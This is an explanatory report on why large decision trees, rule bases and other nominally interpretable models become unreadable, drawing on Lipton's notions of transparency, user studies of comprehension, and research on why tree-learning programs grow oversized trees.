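# Why large rule bases, decision trees and graphs become unreadable to people, and what can be done about it

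## What makes a model readable, and how size enters

Interpretability research in machine learning studies whether people can understand how a model reaches its answers. Much of this work concerns neural networks, which store what they have learned as large arrays of unlabelled numbers. Other models have parts that a person can read, such as a rule in ordinary words, a test of a patient's blood pressure or a box in a diagram marked "fever". People who have to check or contest decisions, for example in lending or medicine, often prefer these models for that reason.

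The textbook examples of such models are small, with perhaps ten rules that fit on a page. A rule base in daily use can hold thousands, and hardly anyone can say what they do together, even though each rule is still legible on its own. A model is *transparent in form* if every part of it has a stated meaning and can be inspected. It is *readable* if a person can follow it well enough to predict what it will do and say why. A model can stay transparent in form at any size, but it stops being readable once it grows large enough.

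### Five kinds of model

A *decision tree* is a set of tests in which each result leads either to another test or to an end point, called a leaf, that holds the answer. A tree for sorting parcels might test whether a parcel weighs more than two kilos and, if it doesn't, whether it fits through a letterbox.

A *rule base* is a collection of if-then rules that a program applies to facts. One rule might be "if an invoice is 60 days late, the customer is in arrears", and another "if a customer is in arrears, hold new orders". Given an invoice that is 60 days late, the program applies the first rule, then the second, and holds the customer's new orders.

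An *ontology* is a formal list of concepts and their logical relations. A program can combine "every cardiologist is a doctor" with "every doctor has a licence" to derive that every cardiologist has a licence, although nobody wrote that down.

A *Bayesian network* is a graph whose nodes are uncertain quantities and whose arrows show direct probabilistic dependence. For example, a network might have an arrow from "flu" to "fever". If 10% of patients have flu, and 90% of patients with flu and 5% of those without it have a fever, then a patient with a fever has flu with probability 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.045), or two in three.

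A *linear model* multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. A model of flat prices might start at 50,000, add 2,000 for each square metre and subtract 500 for each year of age, which puts a 20-year-old flat of 60 square metres at 160,000.

### A loan tree with five leaves, and one with 500

Suppose a bank decides on small loans with this tree:

- Has the applicant missed a payment in the past year?
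  - Yes: does the applicant have a guarantor?
    - Yes: approve.
    - No: refuse.
  - No: is the applicant's income at least 30,000?
    - Yes: approve.
    - No: is the loan under 5,000?
      - Yes: approve.
      - No: refuse.

An applicant with a clean record, a guarantor and an income of 24,000 asks to borrow 8,000. The applicant's path through the decision tree consists of three test results (no missed payment, income too low, loan too large) and ends in a refusal. A clerk can give the applicant those three results as the reason.

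A reader can also look at all five leaves together and find a fault. The tree tests for a guarantor only after a missed payment, so this applicant would have been approved if they had missed a payment last year. Whoever built the tree presumably did not intend that. Finding the fault requires comparing two leaves, so a reader who follows a single path will miss it.

The bank's tree could grow to 500 leaves while its tests stay just as simple. A tree of yes-or-no tests with *L* leaves has *L* − 1 tests. If it branches evenly, its longest path has log₂ *L* tests, rounded up, so doubling the number of leaves adds only one test to that path.

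| | Loan tree | Evenly branching tree with 500 leaves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tests in the whole tree | 4 | 499 |
| Tests on the longest path | 3 | 9 |
| Conditions to read when going through every path | 12 | 4,488 |
| Pairs of leaves to compare | 10 | 124,750 |

The clerk can still explain one refusal, now in nine lines at most. But checking every pair of leaves by hand for faults like the one with the guarantor would take nearly 350 hours, at ten seconds a pair.

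*Total size* is the number of parts in the whole model, and *path length* is the number of steps needed to reach one particular answer. In an evenly branching tree, the total size is much larger than the path length. A lopsided tree can require more steps for a single case, since the longest path in a tree with 500 leaves could in principle have 499 tests. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) gives the tree's maximum depth as the general bound on path length.

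*Learning Auditable Classifier Models* (Krishnamoorthy, 2026) reports the number of conditions a reviewer must read to audit a complete model separately from the average number behind one prediction. The whole-model count can be large even for additive models, which researchers usually class as interpretable. An additive model's output is a sum of separate contributions, each depending on one or two inputs. On a breast cancer dataset with 30 inputs, the paper counted more than 12,000 units of inspection for one widely used kind of additive model.

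In other models, a person cannot follow even a single prediction. A boosting ensemble adds up the outputs of many trees. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025) gives the example of an ensemble of 500 trees, each six tests deep, which takes 32,000 rules to write out. Every prediction uses all 500 trees, so tracing one case means working through about 3,000 tests.

### Lipton's three notions

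Most of the vocabulary for this subject comes from Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, which splits transparency into three notions.

*Simulatability* concerns the entire model. A person should be able to take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the prediction. Lipton noticed that this is ambiguous for trees, because the number of nodes may grow much faster than the path from root to leaf. He suggested that there may be two subtypes, one based on the model's total size and one on the computation needed for a prediction. The literature has not settled on either, and *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of surveys, allows both. The tree with 500 leaves passes on path length and fails on total size, so a reader learns very little from the word "simulatable"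 unless the measure is stated.

*Decomposability* means that each part of a model can be understood on its own. A node that reads "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150" meets this standard, but a node that tests an anonymous, heavily processed input does not. Making a model larger does not directly reduce its decomposability. But Lipton warns against trusting the parts too far, even in a small model. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy or weak immunity. A reader who takes that weight at face value can draw the wrong conclusion, even though the weight is legible.

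*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the procedure that learns the model. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that training converges to a unique solution. Even a procedure with such a guarantee can produce a model that nobody can take in as a whole.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a broad survey, treats these notions as levels of transparency that a model loses as it grows. A small decision tree is simulatable. A larger one is only decomposable, because a person can examine its parts but cannot evaluate the whole. If the tree grows further and its tests become more complicated, only algorithmic transparency remains. The survey describes the same progression for rule sets, which people must break into chunks at some size, and for Bayesian networks with too many variables. It does not give the sizes at which a model moves from one level to the next.

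Researchers often cap a tree's depth to keep it small enough for a person to understand as a whole. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) does this in a benchmark that still uses Lipton's three notions. A cap of three tests allows at most eight leaves. Raising the cap quickly weakens this protection, because a tree ten tests deep can have 1,024 leaves.

### When the neural network is the smaller model

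Lipton concluded from the vagueness of "reasonable time" that "neither linear models, rule-based systems, nor decision trees are intrinsically interpretable," which many people in the field had resisted. Human capacity is limited, so every family of models includes some that people can't work through in a reasonable time, whatever "reasonable" means exactly. An unwieldy rule list or a deep tree could be less transparent than a comparatively compact neural network. Lipton made this point conceptually, without an experiment, but arithmetic can provide an example.

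Suppose a committee of 21 members passes a motion when at least 11 vote yes. A single artificial neuron, the basic unit of a neural network, can compute the result. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and outputs yes if the sum reaches a threshold. Anyone can read this model, because every weight is 1 and the threshold is 11.

A decision tree that tests one vote at a time needs at least 705,432 leaves for the same job. A path can end in "passed" only once it has found 11 yes votes. There are 352,716 ways to choose 11 members out of 21, and each needs its own leaf, because a vote in which exactly those 11 say yes cannot share a leaf with one in which a different 11 do. By the same reasoning, "rejected" needs another 352,716 leaves. No path is longer than 21 tests, and each test is a simple question such as "did member 7 vote yes?" *On the Trade-off between the Number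 of Nodes and the Number of Trees* (Akutsu, Melkman and Takasu, 2023) cites the general result that, for a majority vote among *n* inputs, the number of nodes in a single tree grows at least in proportion to 2ⁿ/√*n*.

The committee example suits a single neuron, but no single neuron can reproduce the loan tree. In that tree, a missed payment turns a refusal into an approval for a low-income applicant with a guarantor, and an approval into a refusal for a well-paid applicant without one. A neuron has only one weight on "missed payment", which cannot be both positive and negative. A model's type is therefore a poor guide to its readability unless one also knows how large a model of that type the task requires. The committee example also does not show that networks in practical use are readable, since they are much larger than one neuron and their inner units seldom have a stated meaning.

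Krishnamoorthy points out that each rule in an ordered list takes effect only if all the earlier ones have failed, because the program applies the first rule whose conditions hold. A reader therefore needs the first 79 rules to know when rule 80 applies. So growth does damage the decomposability of an ordered rule list, even though each line stays legible.

### What a reader grasps in a small model

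In *ML interpretability*, the philosopher Tim Räz (2024) asks why people understand simple models at all, and finds different answers for linear models and trees. A linear model behaves the same way everywhere. In the flat-price model, one more square metre adds 2,000 to the price of any flat, so a reader who has examined one flat has learned something about all of them. A tree can behave differently in each region, so a reader who has checked 499 leaves still knows nothing about the 500th. People understand a tree from the top, by seeing how it divides up the cases, so the division has to be small enough to see.

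Räz therefore considers only small trees interpretable, and treats interpretability as a matter of degree, with no fixed size at which it ends. Linear models also become less interpretable as the number of inputs grows, but readers can ignore inputs that a model never uses, so a small tree remains understandable even when the data has hundreds of columns. Besides the size of the model, Räz lists the number of inputs, the curvature of the model's responses and the complexity of the interactions between inputs, and sees no way to combine these factors into one score.

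Kathleen Creel, also a philosopher, thinks a person can be able to trace any single case and still not understand the model. *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* distinguishes knowing which algorithm a program carries out (functional transparency), knowing how the code carries it out (structural transparency) and knowing what happened on a particular run, with its hardware and data (run transparency). Having one of these does not guarantee another. Creel objects to definitions of transparency that rely on stepping through a calculation, and describes a program that nobody would call transparent, in which the only path anyone can trace leads immediately to an error message. Tracing every path would be better, but for a long program it could take more than a lifetime, and even then a person might not see how the steps work together. Creel's examples are scientific software and neural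 networks, but the argument also applies to the large loan tree, where the clerk with the nine-line explanation knows only one of the 500 paths.

*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) includes the reader's limits in its formal definition of interpretability. It requires that the model and user agree on the meaning of each concept and, as a separate condition, that the model combine concepts only in ways the user can tractably reason about. The paper gives the example of a rule with a thousand conditions, which has a definite meaning but is of no use to a human. In this report's terms, the rule is transparent in form but unreadable.

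### 200 rules or 100,000

Luke Muehlhauser wrote *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* in 2013 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety research group he then headed. He described what he took to be a common view, that AI systems built from logical statements are typically more transparent than statistical ones. The first complication he listed was scale. A logical system of 200 rules might be more transparent than a Bayesian network of 200 nodes, he wrote, but he asked whether that would still be true with 100,000 rules and 100,000 nodes.

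Muehlhauser gave no answer, though he leaned a little towards the network because one can at least query it for what it "believes" about some matter, which is not always possible with the logical system. That objection seems too strong for simple if-then rules, since a program can run them and report whether a conclusion follows. It applies better to richer logics, in which a search for a proof may never finish. Muehlhauser also noted that a Bayesian network with hundreds of nodes that match no human concept need not be any clearer than a large neural network. He asked, too, how much of a system's transparency lies in the system and how much in the interface people use to inspect it.

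Querying returns one answer at a time, so it helps most when the obstacle is path length. It helps less with checking whether 100,000 rules contain a fault like the one in the loan tree, because the person has to know what to ask. The comparison also wrongly treats a rule and a node as equal units, since a yes-or-no node with five yes-or-no parents needs a table of 32 probabilities. Experiments are needed to show how many rules or nodes people can follow. The answer bears on a larger dispute over whether an advanced AI built from symbols would be any easier to understand than a neural network.

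## How much of a model people can follow

Anyone who traces a case through a model has to remember several things at once, such as the facts of the case, their place in the model and any intermediate results. Working memory, which holds these things, is small. The psychologist George Miller estimated in 1956 that it holds about seven items. Nelson Cowan reviewed later experiments in 2001 and put the figure closer to four when people cannot rehearse or group the items.

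A single item can hold a lot of information, though. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) illustrates Miller's point with the letters CIAFBINSA. Someone who recognises CIA, FBI and NSA has three items to remember instead of nine. Psychologists call such a group a chunk. An experienced clerk remembers "in arrears" as one chunk, while a newcomer has to remember that it means an invoice is 60 days late. The same rule therefore takes up more of one reader's memory than another's, so Miller's seven and Cowan's four can't be converted into a fixed number of rules.

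In *How Many Variables Can Humans Process?* (2005), Graeme Halford and colleagues tested a limit more directly relevant to models by asking people to interpret graphs in which the effect of one variable depended on the values of others. The loan tree has a simple case of this, because a guarantor helps only an applicant who has missed a payment. Participants became slower and less accurate when the number of interacting variables rose from three to four, and they did no better than guessing with five.

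Halford's task gave people no way to deal with the variables one at a time, but a decision tree does, because each test settles one variable. A clerk can therefore follow the nine tests on a path of the 500-leaf tree, even though nobody could picture how nine variables act together. The reader also has the tree on paper and needn't memorise it. Memory research gives good reason to expect that people will struggle to understand whole models of quite modest size, but finding the sizes at which this happens takes experiments with people using actual models.

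### Tables and trees

Researchers mostly assumed that people find smaller models easier to understand, and were slow to test it. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019) quotes a complaint from 2000 that no study had shown the assumption to be true.

*An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) was among the first studies to test how much of a model people can follow. Business students who had never used any of the formats worked with credit-scoring models. They classified cases, checked whether a model agreed with a statement, and judged whether two models were equivalent. With larger models they gave fewer correct answers, took longer and felt less confident. Huysmans and colleagues proposed that a model stops being useful in practice beyond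 a certain complexity. The students did better with decision tables, in which exactly one entry applies to each case, than with trees or rules.

The effect of size was weaker in some parts of the study. Fürnkranz and his co-authors also object that the study does not report what the students knew about lending, so unfamiliarity with the subject may explain some of the difficulty.

Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, avoided that problem by using trees that sort animals into classes such as mammals and reptiles. Their 69 respondents were researchers, IT specialists and students in Slovenia and Croatia, of whom 52 completed the full survey of 98 questions. The trees had between 3 and 11 leaves. Respondents did four kinds of task with them:

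- classify an animal;
- explain which of its properties would have to change to put it in another class;
- validate a statement about animals against the tree;
- discover an unusual property that a few members of a class have, such as being a bird that doesn't fly.

The researchers varied the number of leaves separately from what they call question depth, the depth of the deepest leaf a person must reach to answer. Question depth, a measure of path length, had the strongest effect of anything they tested. When people classified animals, a deeper question significantly lengthened the answer time in 13 of 18 comparisons. The number of leaves had less effect, and none on trivial questions whose answer lay near the root.

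The gap between the two measures narrowed for validating and discovering, because those tasks require reading more of the tree. Lipton left open whether simulatability should depend on total size or on path length. These results suggest that path length matters most for handling one case, and that total size starts to matter when the question concerns the whole model.

Respondents classified animals correctly 98% of the time but found the unusual property only 73% of the time. On the latter task, people with a doctorate in data mining scored 89% and students 64%.

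When respondents rated entire trees, their ratings had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of leaves across 11 trees, but only 0.57 with tree depth. Respondents also compared trees side by side, on a scale where 3 meant "much more comprehensible". On average, they preferred a tree with 4 leaves to one with 10 by 1.92 points, a diagram to the same tree as plain text by 2.31, and meaningful names for the tests and classes to meaningless ones by 1.54. They preferred a tree with its shorter branches on the left to a randomly ordered one by only 0.56 points. Each of these averages comes from a single question, so the ranking is only a rough guide, but showing a tree as plain text seems to make it harder to understand by about as much as adding six leaves.

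On average, respondents rated none of the trees as difficult to comprehend. The study therefore shows trees becoming harder to use, but it didn't include any large enough to be unreadable. Piltaver and colleagues left out large trees to keep the text legible on screen and because people rarely use them in practice. They warn against extending their conclusions to large trees.

### The same decisions from a smaller tree

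A larger tree usually makes finer distinctions, so a reader's difficulty could come from the subject rather than the tree's size. Keller, Czienskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Assessment in Peacekeeping*, removed this ambiguity by comparing models that make identical decisions. Their 186 participants, nearly all without military experience, played a soldier at a checkpoint, watching videos of approaching vehicles and classifying each vehicle as hostile or not from three yes-or-no cues.

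One group used a sparse tree, which could stop after any cue and had four end points. Another used a complete tree, which always went through all three cues and had eight end points. The third group used a table of the same eight cue combinations. Each participant trained until they had classified every combination correctly five times in a row, which took at least 40 trials.

| | Sparse tree | Complete tree | Table |
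| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| End points or entries | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Median trials to learn it | 47 | 52.5 | 50.5 |
| Average error rate | 10% | 13% | 13% |
| Participants who later reproduced it perfectly | 94% | 79% | 48% |

The last row comes from a surprise memory test after training. People who scored low on a numeracy test tended to remember the complete tree and the table less well than others did, but they remembered the sparse tree equally well. Most of the detailed statistics show small or medium effects, although the paper's abstract describes all the effects as large. The clearest difference is between recall of the sparse tree and recall of the table.

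Format also affected how well people remembered a model. They remembered the complete tree better than the table, although the two were equally large. Eight users of the complete tree and nine users of the table reported that they had replaced their model with a one-line rule: a vehicle with a single occupant and at least one further warning sign is hostile. Only one user of the sparse tree did this. Readers can evidently simplify a model if they can spot a regularity in it, which is easier with eight entries than with 500.

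The experiment can't say which kind of smallness helped, because the sparse tree had both fewer end points and shorter paths.

### New concepts cost more than extra lines

A rule base can grow when people add rules, lengthen existing ones, or define new concepts for other rules to use. Lage and colleagues measured these separately, using decision sets, which are collections of rules that a reader scans for the one that applies. The rules stated which foods an alien would like or which drugs would suit it, so nobody could draw on prior knowledge.

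The researchers recruited 900 online workers, 150 for each of six experiments. Many rushed through to get paid, and the analysis included only the 367 who passed the practice questions. These participants predicted a recommendation, checked one they were given, or said whether changing one fact about the alien would affect whether a recommendation was right.

Going from two lines to ten added roughly ten seconds to the time people took to answer correctly, or about one second per line. Going from one new concept to five added 20 seconds or more, about six seconds per concept. Repeating the same conditions in more rules added a few seconds at most, which was not statistically significant. The slowdown from new concepts was significant for both foods and drugs, while the slowdown from extra lines was significant for only one of the two.

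None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. The instructions told participants to put accuracy before speed, so the difficulty probably made them slower instead. In pilot studies with a time limit, accuracy was much lower. A clerk with a queue of applicants might therefore make mistakes in cases where Lage's participants only took longer.

The design also affects the comparison between lines and concepts. Participants had to work out every new concept to reach the answer, but they could skim past lines that did not apply. Extra concepts therefore added steps, while extra lines mainly added to the total size. On this reading, the result agrees with Piltaver's, where the number of steps to an answer mattered more than the number of leaves. The result does not show that defining concepts is a worse way to build a rule base than writing more rules.

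Participants were also faster when each rule included a concept's full definition than when the concept had a name and was defined on its own line. The difference was 8 seconds for foods and 13 for drugs. This result is harder to reconcile with the research on chunks, which implies that a name should help by turning several conditions into one item. But the letters CIA are a chunk only for people who already know them, and a reader who met a name a minute ago may have to look it up. Lage and colleagues did not test familiar concepts, though they cite an experiment in which recognisable intermediate concepts sometimes made people faster.

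### Working a model by hand

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, tested Lipton's simulatability by having people work through models themselves. They recruited 1,000 participants online and analysed the answers of 930 who passed an attention check and said they had made a full effort.

Each participant worked through a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network. A logistic regression is a linear model whose total is converted into a probability. The models used artificial data with two to five inputs, and participants followed worksheets listing what to multiply and add. The researchers then changed one input slightly and asked for the new answer, but gave participants no space to redo the calculation.

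| Model | Correct on the first input | Correct after the change | Correct on both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

All the answers were yes or no, so guessing would have scored 50% in each of the first two columns. After the change, participants did no better than guessing on the neural network. They did best on the trees, but even there almost a quarter got the first answer wrong.

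Slack and colleagues wanted a measure of size that would work for every type of model, so they counted the elementary operations, such as lookups and comparisons, needed to run a model on a given input. In their example tree, a path of five tests takes 17 operations and a path of ten takes 32. Participants needed more time as the count rose, and some spent over half an hour on a neural network. Trees were the only models for which accuracy clearly fell as the count rose. Because participants consistently failed on the largest networks, Slack and colleagues tentatively suggest that people struggle beyond 100 operations.

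That figure is weak evidence for a general limit. Only the neural networks were that large, so the cause could be the type of model rather than the number of operations, a caveat given in the paper. The measure also counts only the operations used for a particular input, so any limit near 100 would apply to tracing one case. By the same count, the longest path of the 500-leaf loan tree, with nine tests, takes only 29 operations.

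### Seeing the workings and missing the mistake

People want to see inside a model partly so that they can notice when it is wrong, and rarely just to trace a case correctly. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether seeing inside helps, in preregistered experiments with 3,800 participants. The models predicted the prices of flats from either two or eight features. Some participants saw how the model worked, while others saw only its inputs and output (a black box). The models all made the same predictions.

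People who saw the workings of the two-feature model were best at predicting its output, which fits the other experiments. But they did not follow the model's advice any more closely. Participants who could see a model's workings were also less able to notice and correct its sizable mistakes than those who could not.

The paper tentatively attributes this to information overload. A person studying a list of weights has less attention left for the flat, and may fail to notice that the flat is unusual and the price absurd. If that explanation is right, displaying a model in full can defeat one of the main purposes of displaying it, even when the model is a simple sum. The result applies to people judging individual predictions. Someone auditing the weights, with no flats to price, might well benefit from seeing them.

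### When people prefer the longer rule

There is also evidence that people sometimes prefer larger models. Fürnkranz and his co-authors explain much of the disagreement by separating two properties. A model is more *comprehensible* if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases. It is more *plausible* if people are more likely to accept it, and they can reject a rule even when it is easy to apply.

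In an experiment on plausibility, online workers saw pairs of machine-learned rules that differed in length but were about equally general. In one pair, the short rule classified a mushroom as edible if it smelled of anise, while the long rule required a broad gill, a smooth stalk above the ring, a single ring and brown spores. In total, 258 people gave 1,002 judgments on 158 pairs.

People tended to find longer rules more plausible when the rules were about mushrooms or the quality of life in cities. The correlations between extra length and preference were 0.37 and 0.20, on a scale from −1 to 1. Length made no significant difference in the other two domains, films and traffic accidents.

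Some of this preference for longer rules comes from misreading "and". In logic, each condition joined by "and" narrows a rule, but in ordinary speech "he invited friends and colleagues" means that he invited both groups. The researchers repeated the experiment with extra screening questions that only people who read "and" in the logical sense would get right. The preference then disappeared for cities and fell to 0.28 for mushrooms. The share of workers who failed the entry quiz rose from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms. Apparently many lay readers misunderstand "and", one of the most common words in a rule base, so even a small rule base can confuse them.

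Readers also judge a rule by how reliable it looks. In another experiment on films, participants saw how often each rule was right and how many films it covered. They preferred rules with higher success rates, regardless of how many films the rules covered. Longer rules can fit the data more closely, so they tend to have higher success rates on fewer cases and look better than the evidence warrants.

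Other reasons for liking longer rules are sensible. The rule "If it has a trunk, it is an elephant" is enough to pick out elephants, but it tells a reader little about them. Adding the tusks, big ears and thick grey skin gives a fuller picture. Fürnkranz and his co-authors also report a 1993 study in which medical experts rejected a decision tree's rules because they were too short. The experts preferred a display that showed the weight of every attribute, with the attributes sorted into those for and against the diagnosis. A doctor who knows six signs of a disease has some reason to distrust a rule that checks only one.

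The study most often cited for the view that larger models can be clearer is by Allahyari and Lavesson (2011), who asked students to compare pairs of trees and rule sets. Later papers give conflicting accounts of its results. According to Fürnkranz and colleagues, 100 students judged the larger models more understandable for data on labour contracts, a subject they were expected to know, and the smaller models more understandable for data on contact lenses, which they were not expected to know. Piltaver and colleagues describe a study of 50 students who found more complex models less understandable. In both accounts the students gave their opinion of the models, so the study measured preference and gives little evidence of whether they could have used the larger models correctly.

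People's opinions of a model sometimes match their performance with it. In Piltaver's survey, people rated a question as harder when it took them longer, and Lage's participants were less satisfied with explanations that slowed them down. Lage and colleagues add that workers who earn more by finishing sooner have a reason to like quick tasks. In both studies people had just used the model, whereas the participants who preferred longer rules had only read them.

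Professionals' preferences are also a poor guide to which format is easiest to follow. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* compared ways of presenting a conversational AI's reasons to 22 clinicians who used it to diagnose lung disease. The clinicians trusted and liked highlighted text most, but decision trees took the least mental effort. The format had no detectable effect on diagnostic accuracy, though 22 people are too few to rule one out.

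Studies have reached different conclusions about whether smaller models are easier to understand, largely because they measured different things. Experiments that measured performance mostly found that people use smaller models faster, and some found that people also use them more accurately. The studies that favour larger models measured how convincing people find them. An organisation that chooses between two rule bases by asking its staff which they prefer could easily end up with the one they apply less well.

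### No sharp threshold, and little data on large models

In these experiments, performance declined gradually as models grew, and none found a size at which understanding suddenly collapsed. The decline was already measurable between four end points and eight, or between two features and eight. These results don't support a rule such as "no more than seven conditions". Miller's seven refers to items held in memory, and a reader with the model on a screen isn't relying on memory alone.

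The best size may also depend on what people need to learn from the model. Cohen Arbiv, Lovat and colleagues, in *Optimizing Decision Trees for Enhanced Human Comprehension*, used rules from decision trees to train people to recognise cases of suspected cancer. More rules conveyed more knowledge but risked overloading the learner, so the researchers ran experiments to look for the most effective subset instead of fixing a number in advance.

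Nearly all the models tested were tiny compared with those that cause trouble in practice. Piltaver's largest tree had 11 leaves, and a tree with 500 is about 45 times that size. Lage's longest decision set had ten lines, while Muehlhauser asked about 100,000 rules. If each extra line still added one second, scanning such a rule base for a single answer would take about 28 hours. The real time could be longer, because people tire and lose their place, or far shorter, because a search function would find the relevant rules. Lage and colleagues think it hard to imagine anyone finding a tree of 5,000 nodes as interpretable as one of five. That intuition is surely right, but the experiments do not show how steeply interpretability declines between those sizes.

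The participants were also mostly beginners. Someone who has maintained a rule base for ten years will have learned to see much of it as familiar chunks, so results from online workers probably understate what such a person can do with a small model. Piltaver's data-mining experts outperformed the students. It is unknown whether practice helps as much with a model of 500 parts.

Finally, most of the tasks concerned a single case. Few participants had to compare parts of a model, as a reader must to find the loan tree's fault with the guarantor. Huysmans's students did something similar when they judged whether two models were equivalent, as did Piltaver's respondents when they searched a tree for an unusual property. The students among Piltaver's respondents got this search wrong more than a third of the time, on trees with at most 11 leaves.

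## Why decision trees grow large

Researchers kept the trees in those experiments small on purpose. Programs that learn trees from data often produce far larger ones, and *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (van der Linden, Vos and colleagues, 2024) reports some with tens of thousands of nodes. Trees grow this large partly because the program fits chance patterns in the data as if they were real, and partly because a tree can need a thousand leaves to express what ten rules can.

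### How a program grows a tree

Most tree-learning programs build a tree by repeatedly splitting the training cases. The program starts with all the cases in one group, tries every available test, and chooses the one that best separates the outcomes. It splits the group by that test and repeats the process on each part. It stops splitting a group when all its cases have the same outcome or the tree reaches a size limit. The group then becomes a leaf, which the program labels with the group's most common outcome.

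Suppose a bank has records of 100 loans, of which customers repaid 60 and defaulted on 40. A common measure of how mixed a group is, Gini impurity, is the chance that two loans drawn at random from it (returning the first before drawing the second) had different outcomes. For the whole group it is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. The program compares the possible first tests by the average impurity they leave behind:

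| Test | If yes | If no | Average impurity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missed a payment in the past year? | 5 repaid, 25 defaulted | 55 repaid, 15 defaulted | 0.32 |
| Income at least 30,000? | 35 repaid, 15 defaulted | 25 repaid, 25 defaulted | 0.46 |

The program picks the missed payment as its test, then looks for the best next test separately among the 30 customers who missed one and the 70 who didn't.

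Researchers call this procedure greedy because it takes the best split available now and never reconsiders it. It is fast, but in theory it can produce trees arbitrarily larger than necessary. Finding the best tree of a given size is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that is fast on every dataset. When van der Linden and colleagues generated artificial data from trees with eight leaves, CART, a standard greedy program, learned to classify new cases perfectly but used 11 leaves.

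The stopping rule also contributes to a tree's growth. If two almost identical customers had different outcomes, a program without a size limit keeps trying to separate them, for example by a few months' difference in age. The only firm limit on the tree's size is one leaf per training case, and that limit rises with every case the bank adds.

### More data, more leaves

To counter this, programs usually prune the tree after growing it, replacing a branch with a single leaf where the branch doesn't seem to improve predictions. If pruning worked as intended, a tree would stop growing once it had captured the real patterns, even if more data were added.

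In *The Effects of Training Set Size on Decision Tree Complexity*, Oates and Jensen (1997) grew trees from 19 datasets with five pruning methods, increasing the share of the data they used in steps of 5%. Tree size often grew linearly with the amount of data, even after accuracy had stopped improving.

Their most detailed results concern the default pruning method of C4.5, a widely used tree-learning program. On 16 of the 19 datasets, accuracy levelled off before the program had used all the data, but the tree kept growing. Discarding the surplus cases at random made these trees 38% smaller on average and lowered accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points. On half of these datasets, the smaller tree was more accurate. Oates and Jensen identified three of the five pruning methods as failing to control the growth, so the choice of method matters.

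One technique shrinks trees by removing training cases that look like outliers. When researchers re-examined it, they found that much of the shrinkage came from having fewer cases, regardless of which were removed.

In *Building simple models*, Jensen, Oates and Cohen (1997) argue that trees grow too large because learning programs don't allow for the number of comparisons they make. Suppose an irrelevant test has a 5% chance of looking useful by luck. If a program tries 20 such tests, the chance that at least one looks useful is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A tree-learning program compares many subtrees but judges the best one as if it were the only candidate. More data allows a bigger initial tree with more subtrees to compare, which makes it more likely that some will look useful by luck.

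This can be corrected by demanding stronger evidence when there are more candidates. In the example, if each test passes only when luck would produce its result at most 0.25% of the time, the overall chance of a false find falls back to about 5%. When Jensen and his co-authors adjusted for the number of comparisons, their trees had little or no excess structure.

The order of pruning can also leave a tree too large. Reduced error pruning works upwards from the leaves, replacing a branch with a single leaf if the leaf would make no more errors on cases held back from training. Suppose a branch contains only chance patterns, and 40 held-back loans reach it, 22 repaid and 18 not. A leaf marked "repaid" would make 18 errors, while the branch, which is in effect guessing, would make about 20, so the branch should be replaced. But the program first replaces any smaller parts of the branch that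 do badly on these same loans. This may reduce the branch's errors to 15, fewer than the leaf's 18, so the program keeps the branch.

Oates and Jensen later built a statistical model of this effect. In their model, the chance of removing such a branch is close to 1 if nothing beneath it has been pruned yet, and close to 0 afterwards. Elomaa and Kääriäinen (2001), in *An Analysis of Reduced Error Pruning*, objected that a program pruning from the bottom up never meets the first case, and that the model assumed the same mix of outcomes throughout the branch. Their own analysis dropped that assumption and similarly concluded that the larger a branch of pure noise grows, the less likely the program is to remove it. Their upper limit on that chance falls exponentially as the branch grows. They add that programs often build large trees even when the inputs have nothing to do with the outcome and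 the right tree is a single leaf.

But trees that grow larger with more data sometimes also become more accurate. Catlett (1991), in *Overpruning Large Decision Trees*, doubled the training data in ten noisy domains, including heart disease, sleep disorders and the board game Othello. The pruned trees grew by about 30 to 90%, and they became significantly more accurate in all ten domains. The error rate for Othello fell from 20.8% to 16.8%. On noise-free data from the Space Shuttle, tree size grew only roughly with the cube root of the number of cases, so eight times the data would double the size of the tree.

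Even so, Catlett considered large trees incomprehensible, and cited Donald Michie's view, drawn from years of building expert systems, that a tree must fit within a fairly small "human window". On one set of thyroid data, tree size rose exponentially as the error rate fell. Catlett's solution was to prune beyond the point that was best for accuracy, until the tree met a size limit chosen by the user. The smaller trees were less accurate than the full ones in nine of the ten domains. They were still more accurate than trees of the same size grown from a tenth of the data.

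Results on much larger datasets support Catlett on accuracy. Van der Linden and colleagues ran CART without a depth limit on three datasets of about 44,000 to 940,000 cases. Tree size and accuracy both kept increasing, which contradicts Oates and Jensen. But many of the leaves were unnecessary. With 10,000 cases from an electricity dataset, CART produced more than a hundred leaves, while a method that searches for the best tree under a size limit reached roughly the same accuracy with eight.

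The two sets of results are compatible if some datasets contain more detail to find than others. Once a tree captures all of that detail, further growth adds size without improving accuracy. Until then, a larger tree can be more accurate, though it may be much larger than it needs to be for that accuracy.

### Ten rules or 2,047 leaves

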